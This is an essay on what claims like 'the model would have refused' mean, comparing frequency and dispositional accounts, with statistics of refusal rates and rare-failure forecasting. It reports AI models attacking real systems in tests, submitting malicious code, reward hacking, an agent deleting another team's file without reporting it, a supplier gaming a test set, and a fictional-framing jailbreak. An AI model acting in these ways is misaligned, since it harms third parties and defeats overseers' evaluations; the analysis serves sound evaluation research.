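# Dispositional and frequency accounts of what a deployed AI system would have done

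## What it means to say that a model would have refused

Companies that build AI systems, and the people who test and audit them, often make claims such as "Had a user asked for that, the model would have refused." This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes counterfactuals true of objects such as matches and wine glasses, and the same argument applies to AI systems. Some take the claim about refusal to report a real tendency that the system has whether or not anybody triggers it, while others take it to summarize how the system behaved when people did ask.

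In an invented example, testers sent a pharmacy's chat assistant 2,000 requests for dangerous dosing advice. It refused 1,980 of them, or 99%, and answered the other 20. A customer then typed a request of the same kind but closed the chat window without sending it. Would the assistant have refused if the customer had sent it?

Most people would say that the assistant would probably have refused the request. It is harder to say what that claim describes, since the assistant never received the request.

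### How the assistant produces a reply

Engineers know, at least in outline, the process that would have produced the reply. The pharmacy's software puts the customer's words after a set of standing instructions (what the assistant may discuss, when to send people to a pharmacist) and feeds the whole text to a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how text tends to continue. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

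From there the system works in a loop, and Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates two processes inside each turn of it. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A sampling routine then draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the loop again on the longer text, until an end marker comes up. For an input x and a reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

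P(reply | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The same text gives the same probabilities every time, and the only random step is drawing a token from them. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.01 to a token that opens a helpful answer. Most runs will start with the refusal and about one in a hundred with the helpful answer, and the later tokens will continue whichever was started. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. At zero, the routine always takes the most likely token, and the model becomes very nearly a plain function from input to reply. Beckers points out that changing such settings changes the probabilities, so a model with new settings is in effect a different model.

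Many products also have filters, separate programs that read the request or the reply and can block it. A customer who sees a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter. In the example, "the assistant" therefore means the whole deployed system (the model together with its instructions, sampling settings, filters and tools), and the 1,980 refusals are refusals by that system.

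### The worlds in which the customer pressed send

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true. It can't be true merely because its "if" part is false, since then "if I had struck this match, it would have turned into a fish" would also be true.

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave what is still the most popular account among philosophers. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. The actual world is one of them; some of the others differ from it slightly and some wildly. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. For the pharmacy, these are worlds where the customer presses send and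 everything else stays as near as possible to how it was, with the same wording, model, instructions and filters. A world where the pharmacy switched to another supplier's model that morning is further off and doesn't count. If the assistant refuses in all the closest worlds, the claim is true. (Random draws make that "all" hard to satisfy, a difficulty with a literature of its own.)

On this account, adding detail to the "if" part of a conditional can change whether it is true. A match would light if it were struck, but not if it were struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, it may be true that the assistant would have refused if the customer had sent the request, but false that it would have refused if she had also said she was a nurse on a ward. The two statements do not contradict each other, because the second concerns possible worlds further from the actual one. Whether "it would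 have refused" is true therefore depends on exactly what the speaker is supposing.

The speaker also has to hold some facts fixed and let others vary, a problem Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. The match lights only given oxygen, a dry head and enough friction, so those facts have to stay, but the fact that it did not light has to go. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but he saw that explaining "cotenable" took further counterfactuals, which made the definition circular. Closeness determines which facts to keep without this circularity, though it is only as definite as the notion of similarity behind it, and that notion shifts with the conversation. W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar in command in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or catapults if it is about the weapons he knew.

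Nobody can settle the pharmacy's question by observation, because the customer never sent the message and the chat log is empty. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that only one course of events takes place on any one occasion. Beckers illustrates it with a model that replies "Blue" when someone asks for its favourite colour. The person could have asked about food instead, but no one can observe how the model would have replied on that occasion.

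The obvious remedy is for the pharmacy to recover the customer's draft and send it to the model the next morning. That would produce a real reply, but on a different occasion, so the pharmacy would need an argument that the result applies to the evening before. Beckers argues that if each token is drawn truly at random, the replies a model might have given to a different prompt have the same probabilities as the replies it gives when somebody sends that prompt. Running the model again is then a fair way to sample what might have happened. Beckers adds that the two distributions are numerically the same but differ in meaning, since one concerns what happened and the other what might have happened. The argument gives a distribution of possible replies, not the one reply the customer would have read. It also applies only if the model has stayed the same, so it would not cover a test run after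 the pharmacy changed a filter overnight, because that would be a different system.

### Four readings of the same claim

Much of the philosophical work on such claims uses the idea of a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave in certain conditions. The usual example is fragility. A fragile glass would break if struck. The blow is the stimulus condition, which triggers the disposition, and the breaking is the manifestation. For the assistant, the stimulus condition is a request for dangerous dosing advice and the manifestation is a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that the idea has made philosophers uneasy because a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so two objects may differ only in what they would do in situations that never arise. Goodman found this "ethereal", and much of the later work tries to explain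 dispositions in plainer terms.

On the frequency view, to say that the assistant would have refused the customer's unsent request is to say that it nearly always refuses requests of this kind, where "nearly always" means 1,980 times out of 2,000. There is no further fact, on this view, about what it would have done with that particular request.

On the conditional view, which Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and Quine each accepted in its simplest form, the assistant's disposition to refuse such a request consists in the fact that it would refuse if it received one. The 2,000 tests are evidence that it would refuse, but they do not make this true.

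Defenders of powers reply that something in the assistant must make the conditional true. They call this a power, and they take powers to be basic features of the world, which neither conditionals nor regularities explain. On their view, the assistant has the power to refuse even when nobody is using it.

On the probabilistic view, the disposition has a strength, which is the assistant's probability of refusing. That probability may vary with the wording of the request or the apparent motive of the person asking. "It would have refused" loosely means that the probability was high for a request like the customer's.

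All four camps can accept the 99% refusal rate, but they disagree about how it bears on the unsent request. In a second invented pharmacy, the assistant got the same score on the same 2,000 requests because its supplier had obtained the test set beforehand and built a filter that refuses exact matches to 1,980 of those requests. The model behind the filter answers anything, and the customer's request matches none of the stored ones.

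On the conditional view, the first assistant may well have refused the customer and the second would not have, whatever their scores. A believer in powers would add that the second assistant never had the power to refuse dosing requests, only the power to refuse 1,980 particular strings of text. On the probabilistic view, the second assistant's chance of refusing was high for requests in the test set and close to zero for this one. The frequency theorist has more trouble distinguishing the two assistants. She can object that the second would do badly on fresh requests, but "would" is the word her view was supposed to explain. Or she can count a wider class of requests, including those that customers go on to send, but then her answer depends on which requests belong in the class. And if no customer ever sends a fresh request, the two assistants' records will remain identical.

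*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) rejects the frequency view. It defines an AI system's capabilities and propensities (what it can do and what it is inclined to do) as dispositions, and states that a disposition is "not a statistical regularity". The paper argues that an average test score measures the underlying property only if that property is nothing more than performance on that fixed set of questions, an assumption that testers rarely defend. The second pharmacy is an extreme example of this problem. The criticism of single averages is persuasive, but the method the paper recommends also consists of counting outcomes, while the tester varies the conditions one at a time. A frequency theorist could adopt the whole method without accepting that the counts reveal an intrinsic property of the system, so better experiments alone will not end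 the dispute.

### Who makes such claims, and what rests on them

Courts are already hearing arguments of this kind. In May 2026 the mother and stepfather of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI for claims including wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused Nelson's questions about drug use, but that this changed in 2024 when a new model, GPT-4o, arrived. Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT initially refused and gave guidance only after additional prompts, and that newer safeguards direct users in such situations towards professional help.

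Both sides rely on claims about what would have happened. The family's case depends on what adequate safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI's assurance about its newer safeguards suggests that today's ChatGPT would have behaved differently, but Nelson's mother replied that the company had called GPT-4o safe too. The case also shows that a refusal rate may settle little, because a tester who scored only first replies would have counted the opening refusal as a success.

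Developers make more technical claims when they investigate their own incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic ships with its released products, and the company concluded that the filters for one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. This claim concerns a combination of model and filter that was not running during the incidents. It is about as checkable as a counterfactual can be, because the filter can process the recorded transcripts. But a blocked model may try something else, and the transcripts do not contain what it would have tried.

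Investigators use replays, in which they run a model again from a recorded point, often with one feature of the situation changed. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped an attack when it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the replays. Anthropic concluded that the stop may have been "a lucky outcome". The company warns that its edited transcripts and simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that a model replayed from the middle of a transcript may simply continue bad behaviour already under way.

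Replays also let investigators compare models. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

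Whether Mythos 5 would have stopped had it known that its actions affected the real world depends on how it learns this. AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of events to make plain that its target was a real person, and the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic replayed one of the earlier incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package. Hints that the internet connection was real barely changed what the model did. A single blunt line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route in every replay, though in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

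Auditors face the same gap between what a model did and what it would do, and they often test a different system from the one the public uses. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. The results therefore concern the model more than the product. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate audit, which tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed instances. That finding is a count of past behaviour, and it stays true whatever the models do next. A lab deciding whether to let these models work on its safety research also needs to know whether they, in AISI's words, "actually will misbehave when they have opportunities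 to do so", which the institute calls a significantly harder problem than finding out what a model can do.

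## The frequency view, on which the claim summarises observed behaviour

A frequency theorist wants every claim about how a system "would" behave to be based on a count, as AISI's finding of no confirmed sabotage is. For the pharmacy's assistant, that count is 1,980 refusals in 2,000 requests.

The frequency view is attractive partly because anyone with the logs can check the count. Two testers who disagree about what goes on inside the model can still agree that the count is 1,980. Insurers have long used rates in this way, setting premiums from the share of forty-year-old policyholders who die within a year without knowing the state of any one policyholder's arteries. Statisticians can also attach error bounds to a rate, which show how precise an estimate from a sample of 2,000 is.

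### From Venn's proportions to von Mises's collectives

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn identified probability with a proportion. The simplest version of this idea, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an outcome within a class of actual cases as the proportion of those cases that have the outcome.

The probability of refusal depends on which cases are counted. If the class is the 2,000 test requests, the probability is known to be exactly 0.99. If the class is every dosing request that customers will ever send, the probability is the share of those that the assistant refuses, and the tests provide only a sample. People who quote refusal rates often treat the first probability as if it were the second.

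Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, writing mostly between the two world wars, replaced the actual class with an endless sequence. If r(n) is the number of refusals among the first n requests, the probability of refusal is the limit that r(n)/n approaches as n grows:

P(refusal) = lim r(n)/n as n → ∞

Nobody can send infinitely many requests, so the sequence has to be an imagined continuation of the actual one. Philosophers therefore call this version hypothetical frequentism.

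Von Mises's second condition was that the limit must stay the same in every subsequence that someone could pick out by a rule. The rule may use a case's position and the earlier outcomes, but not the outcome of the case itself. He called a sequence that meets both conditions a collective. Suppose an assistant strictly alternates, refusing the first request, answering the second and so on. The share of refusals approaches one half, but a customer who sends only the even-numbered requests will always get an answer, so von Mises would not call one half a probability here. The mathematicians Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church later restricted the rules that count, because without a restriction some rule will happen to pick out exactly the refusals.

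Von Mises concluded from this that a single case has no probability, because probabilities belong to collectives. In his example of life insurance, the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, the refusal rate belongs to dosing requests as a class and not to the pharmacy customer's unsent message. Reichenbach thought people could still use the rate for a class as a guide to betting on one of its members, and he called such a bet a posit. A 99% refusal rate makes "it would have refused her" a good posit, although the bet can never be settled because she didn't send the message.

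### How far 2,000 tests go

The usual error bound for a rate like the pharmacy's is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For an observed rate p in n trials it runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.99 and n = 2,000 the interval is about 98.46% to 99.35%. The 95% describes the method. If testers drew fresh samples of 2,000 again and again and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the population. As with von Mises and the policyholder, this gives no probability that one particular interval is among the good ones.

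A perfect score needs a different calculation. If the assistant's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Had the assistant refused all 2,000 requests, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 0.15%, or one dangerous answer per 670 requests.

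Both calculations assume that the testers drew their requests independently from one population, and that this is the population they care about. Test requests are often not independent. Suppose the pharmacy's testers wrote 40 basic requests and reworded each one 50 times. If the assistant tends to treat all rewordings of a request alike, the 2,000 results carry much less information than results from 2,000 independent requests. With m rewordings per request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, that leaves an effective sample of about 78, and the interval widens to roughly 93.6% to 99.9%. In the worst case, the assistant always treats all 50 rewordings of a request the same way, so a perfect score amounts to only 40 independent successes, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%.

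The second assumption fails whenever the setting changes, and no formula corrects for this. OpenAI made the point about its own alignment tests in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Adding error bounds also takes the frequency theorist beyond her original claim, which covered only what somebody had counted. A count of 1,980 refusals has no margin of error, so an interval of 98.46% to 99.35% must be about a rate that nobody has counted. That is harmless if the population is real, such as all the dosing requests that customers will send next year, because the interval then estimates an actual share that someone could later check. But if the pharmacy cancels the product before launch, those requests never arrive, and the interval can only be about the share that the assistant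 would have refused.

### Testing what customers actually send

Software engineers have worked for decades on how to choose the right population. In 1993 John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the operational profile, a list of the operations users perform with a program and the probability of each. Testers draw their tests according to these probabilities, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

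The profile can matter more than the sample size. Suppose half of the pharmacy's 2,000 tests were plain dosing questions and the other half came from people who said they were nurses, and that the assistant wrongly answered 1 of the plain questions and 19 of the others. The failure rate across all the tests is 1%. If 95% of real requests are plain, the expected rate in use is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1.9%, or 0.19%. On a ward where 95% of users say they are nurses, the same test results give an expected rate of about 1.8%.

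Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in the same year how little even well-chosen tests can establish about very rare failures. They considered software for aircraft controls, where regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also offered a rule of thumb that if evaluators know only that a system has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

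A similar rule holds for the pharmacy. If we treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, then after n trials without a failure the chance of none in the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,000 clean tests, the chance of no failures is almost exactly one half over the first 2,000 real requests and about 2% over the first 100,000. A strict frequentist rejects the starting assumption, because she considers the assistant's failure rate a fixed number that has no probability. But her method is no more reassuring for the pharmacy, because a rate at her upper bound of 0.15% would mean around 150 dangerous answers in 100,000 requests.

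Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the operational profile. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), divided the possible inputs to an image classifier into small cells. They estimated how often real inputs fall into each cell and how often the classifier errs there, then added up the error rates, weighted by use. The number of cells grows so fast with the complexity of the input that the approach is hard to apply to free text. A company with a running chat assistant can instead draw test requests from its logs, but these reflect past use, which may differ from future use.

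### Forecasting failures too rare to show up in a test

Companies would like to know about failures that happen once in 100,000 requests before they have sent that many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast these failures from much smaller tests.

An ordinary test sends each request once and records whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues wanted to know the probability that one fixed request produces the bad behaviour on a given run, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that the model refuses 100 times out of 100 may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Small probabilities add up across many requests. If a company's customers send 100,000 requests and each has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%.

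The forecast uses only the riskiest requests in the test set. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives them reason to expect a straight line at this end of the scale. If ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds, then for large n

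log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. They fit the line to the ten points and extend it to values of n far beyond the size of the test.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests to the pharmacy's assistant gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 100 runs. Extending the line through those two points gives about one in 10 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and nearly one in three for the riskiest of 100,000. The testers might not have seen any dangerous answers when they make this forecast.

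How well does it work? The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, the team forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Being too low is the dangerous direction, so this is a real improvement. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, which means that some of the misses were enormous. (In absolute terms the errors were small, under 0.02 on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny.)

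Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes little computation but isn't quite what a company cares about. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies to 10,000 requests and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its runs. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of its worst answers were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

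The team tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, far short of the billions of requests that companies handle each day. They expect the trend to continue beyond that range, but this is a guess. They also assume throughout that test requests and real requests come from the same population. They acknowledge that an attacker who studies the model and adjusts his wording breaks this assumption.

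A frequency theorist can accept most of this. She can define the elicitation probability of a request as the limiting share of bad replies when someone runs that exact request repeatedly, which gives even a single wording its own collective. The pharmacy could recover the customer's draft and start such a series, though von Mises would still have said nothing about the one evening when the customer closed the window. The frequency theorist should be bothered by how the team got its numbers. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a reply from the model's token probabilities instead of running each request thousands of times. They had the probability before there were any outcomes to count, which is awkward for someone who thinks a probability is a share of outcomes.

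### Reading a published cheating rate

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) fools the scoring system instead of doing the task properly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

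*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 0.8% of the time in a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Twenty-five scenarios run five times each would make 125 runs, and a single cheat among them would be exactly 0.8%. The other models' rates aren't multiples of 1/125, so the real total was probably larger. The total matters because one cheat in 125 runs has a Wilson interval of about 0.1% to 4.4%, which includes the two Claude models' rate of 4.1%, while ten cheats in 1,250 runs would narrow the interval to between 0.4% and 1.5%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because five runs of one scenario are not five independent tasks. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but the order of the models near the top may be partly due to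 chance.

The rate also depends on what Gray Swan counts as cheating, which includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. Someone else might call that carelessness and get a lower rate from the same logs.

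The 0.8% figure is still not a forecast for a particular customer. The 25 scenarios were not sampled from any customer's actual use, and a test for cheating presumably offers more chances to cheat than ordinary work does. A company that wants to know how often the agent will cheat on the company's tasks would need to sample those tasks.

Percentages in the same tracker can measure different things. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3%. According to iAfrica, these are the shares of cases in which the attacker succeeded within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, the success rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, though this conversion is rough because real attackers learn from their failures. The 2.3% covers up to 15 attempts,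 so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.8% for cheating, which is a rate per run.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a bolder reading in the headline, that such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". This may well be right, but it is a claim about settings that the test didn't include, and anyone who believes it must think that low-stakes and high-stakes cheating have a common source in the model. A strict frequency theorist can't infer that from these counts.

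### Hájek's thirty arguments

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in the 1990s and another fifteen against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. Several of them are directly relevant to systems that nobody has tested.

A finite frequentist holds that a coin nobody tosses has no probability of heads, because it has no frequency of heads. Hájek finds this absurd, since a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Finite frequentism also implies that an AI assistant has no probability of refusing anything until someone sends it a request.

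Frequentists can reply that we should make no claim when we have no data. This is reasonable for AI systems, since a company that quotes a refusal rate for an untested product deserves suspicion. Frequentists can also use the record of similar systems, such as the same model in another shop, if they can say which systems are similar enough. But an engineer who has just installed a filter that blocks every incoming message knows before any test that the assistant would refuse a dosing request, because she has read the code. The finite frequentist has to say that her claim is not yet true or false, because there is no observed behaviour for it to summarise.

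Small classes also cause trouble. An assistant that has received one request and refused it has a refusal rate of 100%, and after three requests the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Pruss (2012) notes in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* that finite frequencies are always fractions, whereas quantum physics also uses irrational probabilities. The problem is milder for large classes. A fair coin tossed 2,000 times has less than a 2% chance of landing heads exactly 1,000 times, so a finite frequentist who looks only at those tosses must say that most fair coins weren't fair. Likewise, if the pharmacy's assistant refuses 1,980 requests in one batch of tests and 1,974 in the next, nearly everyone would attribute the difference to chance. The finite frequentist can agree only if both batches come from a larger population. That reply works for a product with millions of users,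 but a prototype has no such population.

Hypothetical frequentism fills in the missing population with an imagined endless sequence of replies. One difficulty is that the share of refusals depends on the order of the replies. Suppose the sequence repeats 99 refusals followed by one answer, so that the share of refusals approaches 99%. Because there are infinitely many of each, the same replies can be rearranged so that refusals and answers alternate, and the share then approaches 50%. A coin's tosses have a natural order because they come one after another, but a chat assistant may handle thousands of requests at once on different machines. The frequentist can stipulate an order, such as the order in which requests arrive, but it is still odd that the assistant's probability of refusing should depend on it.

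Hájek also objects that a world in which someone tosses a coin for ever is so unlike this one that nobody can say much about what would happen there. This objection is weaker for software than for coins, because a coin wears down, while an engineer can restore a model to exactly the same state before every run. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, offers a more general defence. He argues that Hájek's arguments count against treating the infinite sequence as a separate imaginary world with facts of its own, but that the limit can still serve as an inexact description of a long finite run, much as engineers describe a slightly bumpy surface as flat. This supports the mathematics that statisticians use but does less for the definition of probability, because an untested system has no long finite run either. Pruss, who defends an infinitary form of frequentism against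 some of Hájek's fifteen arguments, grants that fourteen of the fifteen are strong against the standard form.

The most serious problem for the pharmacy's question is that the infinite sequence is itself a counterfactual. Hájek complains that frequentists, who wanted to tie probability to what people can observe, ended up tying it to a sequence nobody will ever observe. On the hypothetical version, "the assistant would probably have refused" means that if customers had gone on sending such requests for ever, the share of refusals would have approached some high number. This has the same form as the claim it explains, with more requests in the "if" part. Von Mises could fairly answer that he set out only to define probability, not to explain "would". But a frequentist who wants to say something about the customer's message must then take an account of "would" from somebody else or go back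 to the actual counts, which do not include that message.

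## The conditional view, on which the claim reports a disposition

The conditional view starts from the word "would", which the frequency theorist had to borrow from somebody else's theory. Ryle, Goodman and Quine held it in its plainest form, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case

Here x is the bearer (the thing that has the disposition), C is the stimulus condition, and M is the manifestation. So a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if somebody struck it.

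Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried to define dispositions without using "would". His rule for solubility was that if a thing is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule doesn't settle whether something that stays dry is soluble, and that Carnap accepted this gap. A similar rule for the pharmacy wouldn't settle whether the assistant would refuse the customer's unsent request. The simple analysis avoids the gap, because it can be true that an assistant would refuse even if nobody ever asks it anything. It also supports the engineer who had read her filter's code but run no tests.

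Philosophers have since applied this kind of definition to AI. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The main difficulty is saying what trying could mean for software.

Few philosophers who work on dispositions still accept the simple analysis as it stands, because in some cases a thing has the disposition but the conditional is false, and in others the conditional is true but the thing lacks the disposition.

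### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin's counterexample circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live even when nothing is touching it and it is dead. The machine can also run on a "reverse cycle", in which it makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Before contact, that wire is live, although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The conditional is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition, as Schrenk (2010) notes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*.

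Some chat products contain a device of this kind, a router, which decides which of several models handles each message. Suppose the pharmacy normally runs a permissive model that would answer any question from anyone, and its router sends every risky-looking message to a more cautious model. The customer has been asking the permissive model about opening hours. If she had sent her dosing request, she would have received a refusal, even though the model she was talking to was not disposed to refuse. The router could also run on a reverse cycle, where a cautious model handles the chat and the router passes any message that mentions a dose to a cheap model that gives medical facts to anyone who asks. In that case she would have got her answer, even though the model she was talking to was disposed to refuse.

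The comparison with the wire is a little loose, because the electro-fink alters the wire, whereas the router changes which model responds and leaves both models unaltered. Whether anything in the chat gains a disposition depends on what counts as an individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses such handovers while asking which part of a chat system, if any, could be a single mind. It favours the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on one conversation. On that view, the customer's chat would have involved two individuals, neither of which changed. A rival view ties the individual to the thread of the conversation, so that one individual turned cautious halfway through, much as the wire turned live. The router is a fink in Martin's strict sense only on the thread view, though it misleads a tester on both.

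Some philosophers resisted Martin's example because of its timing. If a reverse-cycle fink is slow, some current flows before it acts, and the simple analysis survives. If it acts instantly, the example is close to magic, and perhaps nobody should trust their intuitions about it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied that many manifestations take time. If the manifestation is enough current to electrocute somebody, the reverse-cycle fink could just be a fast circuit breaker. A router needs even less speed, because it can read the request and choose a model before the first token of the reply is generated.

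Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998 described a different kind of case, in which the object keeps its disposition. A fragile glass packed in protective material would not break if struck, but it is as fragile as ever, because the packing only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking. Johnston called this masking. Bird called the blocking agent an antidote, and one of his examples was an engineered safeguard, the boron rods that prevent a chain reaction in a nuclear pile.

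A request's framing can mask a disposition to refuse. Suppose the pharmacy runs the cautious model with no router, and the customer says in her draft that she is writing a novel about a poisoner and wants the dose to be realistic. The model would refuse the plain question, but it answers because of the story. The story has not changed the model's weights (the numbers set in training), and the model will refuse the next plain request as firmly as before. Harding and Sharadin say similarly that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, changes the model's performance but not its underlying capabilities. Extending this from capabilities to a disposition to refuse seems natural but is open to doubt. The packing is a separate object from the blow, whereas the story and the request reach the model as a single text, so a critic could say that the customer simply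 applied a different stimulus.

The best-known mimic comes from Lewis, who credits it more or less to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. So the dish would end up broken if it were struck, even though it isn't fragile.

A filter on the model's replies works in nearly the same way. Suppose the pharmacy runs the permissive model, and a filter checks each draft reply. When the filter finds a dangerous dose, it replaces the draft with a polite refusal. The customer would have received a refusal, even though the model is disposed to answer.

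The table below uses the counterfactual that someone at the chat window could check: if the customer had sent her request, she would have received a refusal.

| Case | Bearer | Counterfactual | Disposition to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router brings in a cautious model (fink) | Permissive model | True | Absent |
| Router brings in a cautious model (fink) | Whole system | True | Present |
| Story disarms a cautious model (mask) | Cautious model | False | Present |
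| Story disarms a cautious model (mask) | Whole system | False | Present |
| Filter replaces the draft (mimic) | Permissive model | True | Absent |
| Filter replaces the draft (mimic) | Whole system | True | Present |

If the simple analysis were right, every "true" would be paired with "present" and every "false" with "absent". Four of the six rows don't fit this pattern. For the whole system, the only exception is the story case, because the story comes from outside the system, while the router and the filter are parts of it.

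### Lewis's repair

Martin concluded that no conditional could explain dispositions. Lewis thought this an overreaction and tried a more careful conditional. He began from the causal basis, the property of a glass that joins with a blow to cause the breaking. His reformed analysis says, slightly simplified:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x received s at t and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r

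An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as the molecular structure of a glass. Nobody has to know which property B is. For a language model, it would presumably be some pattern in the weights.

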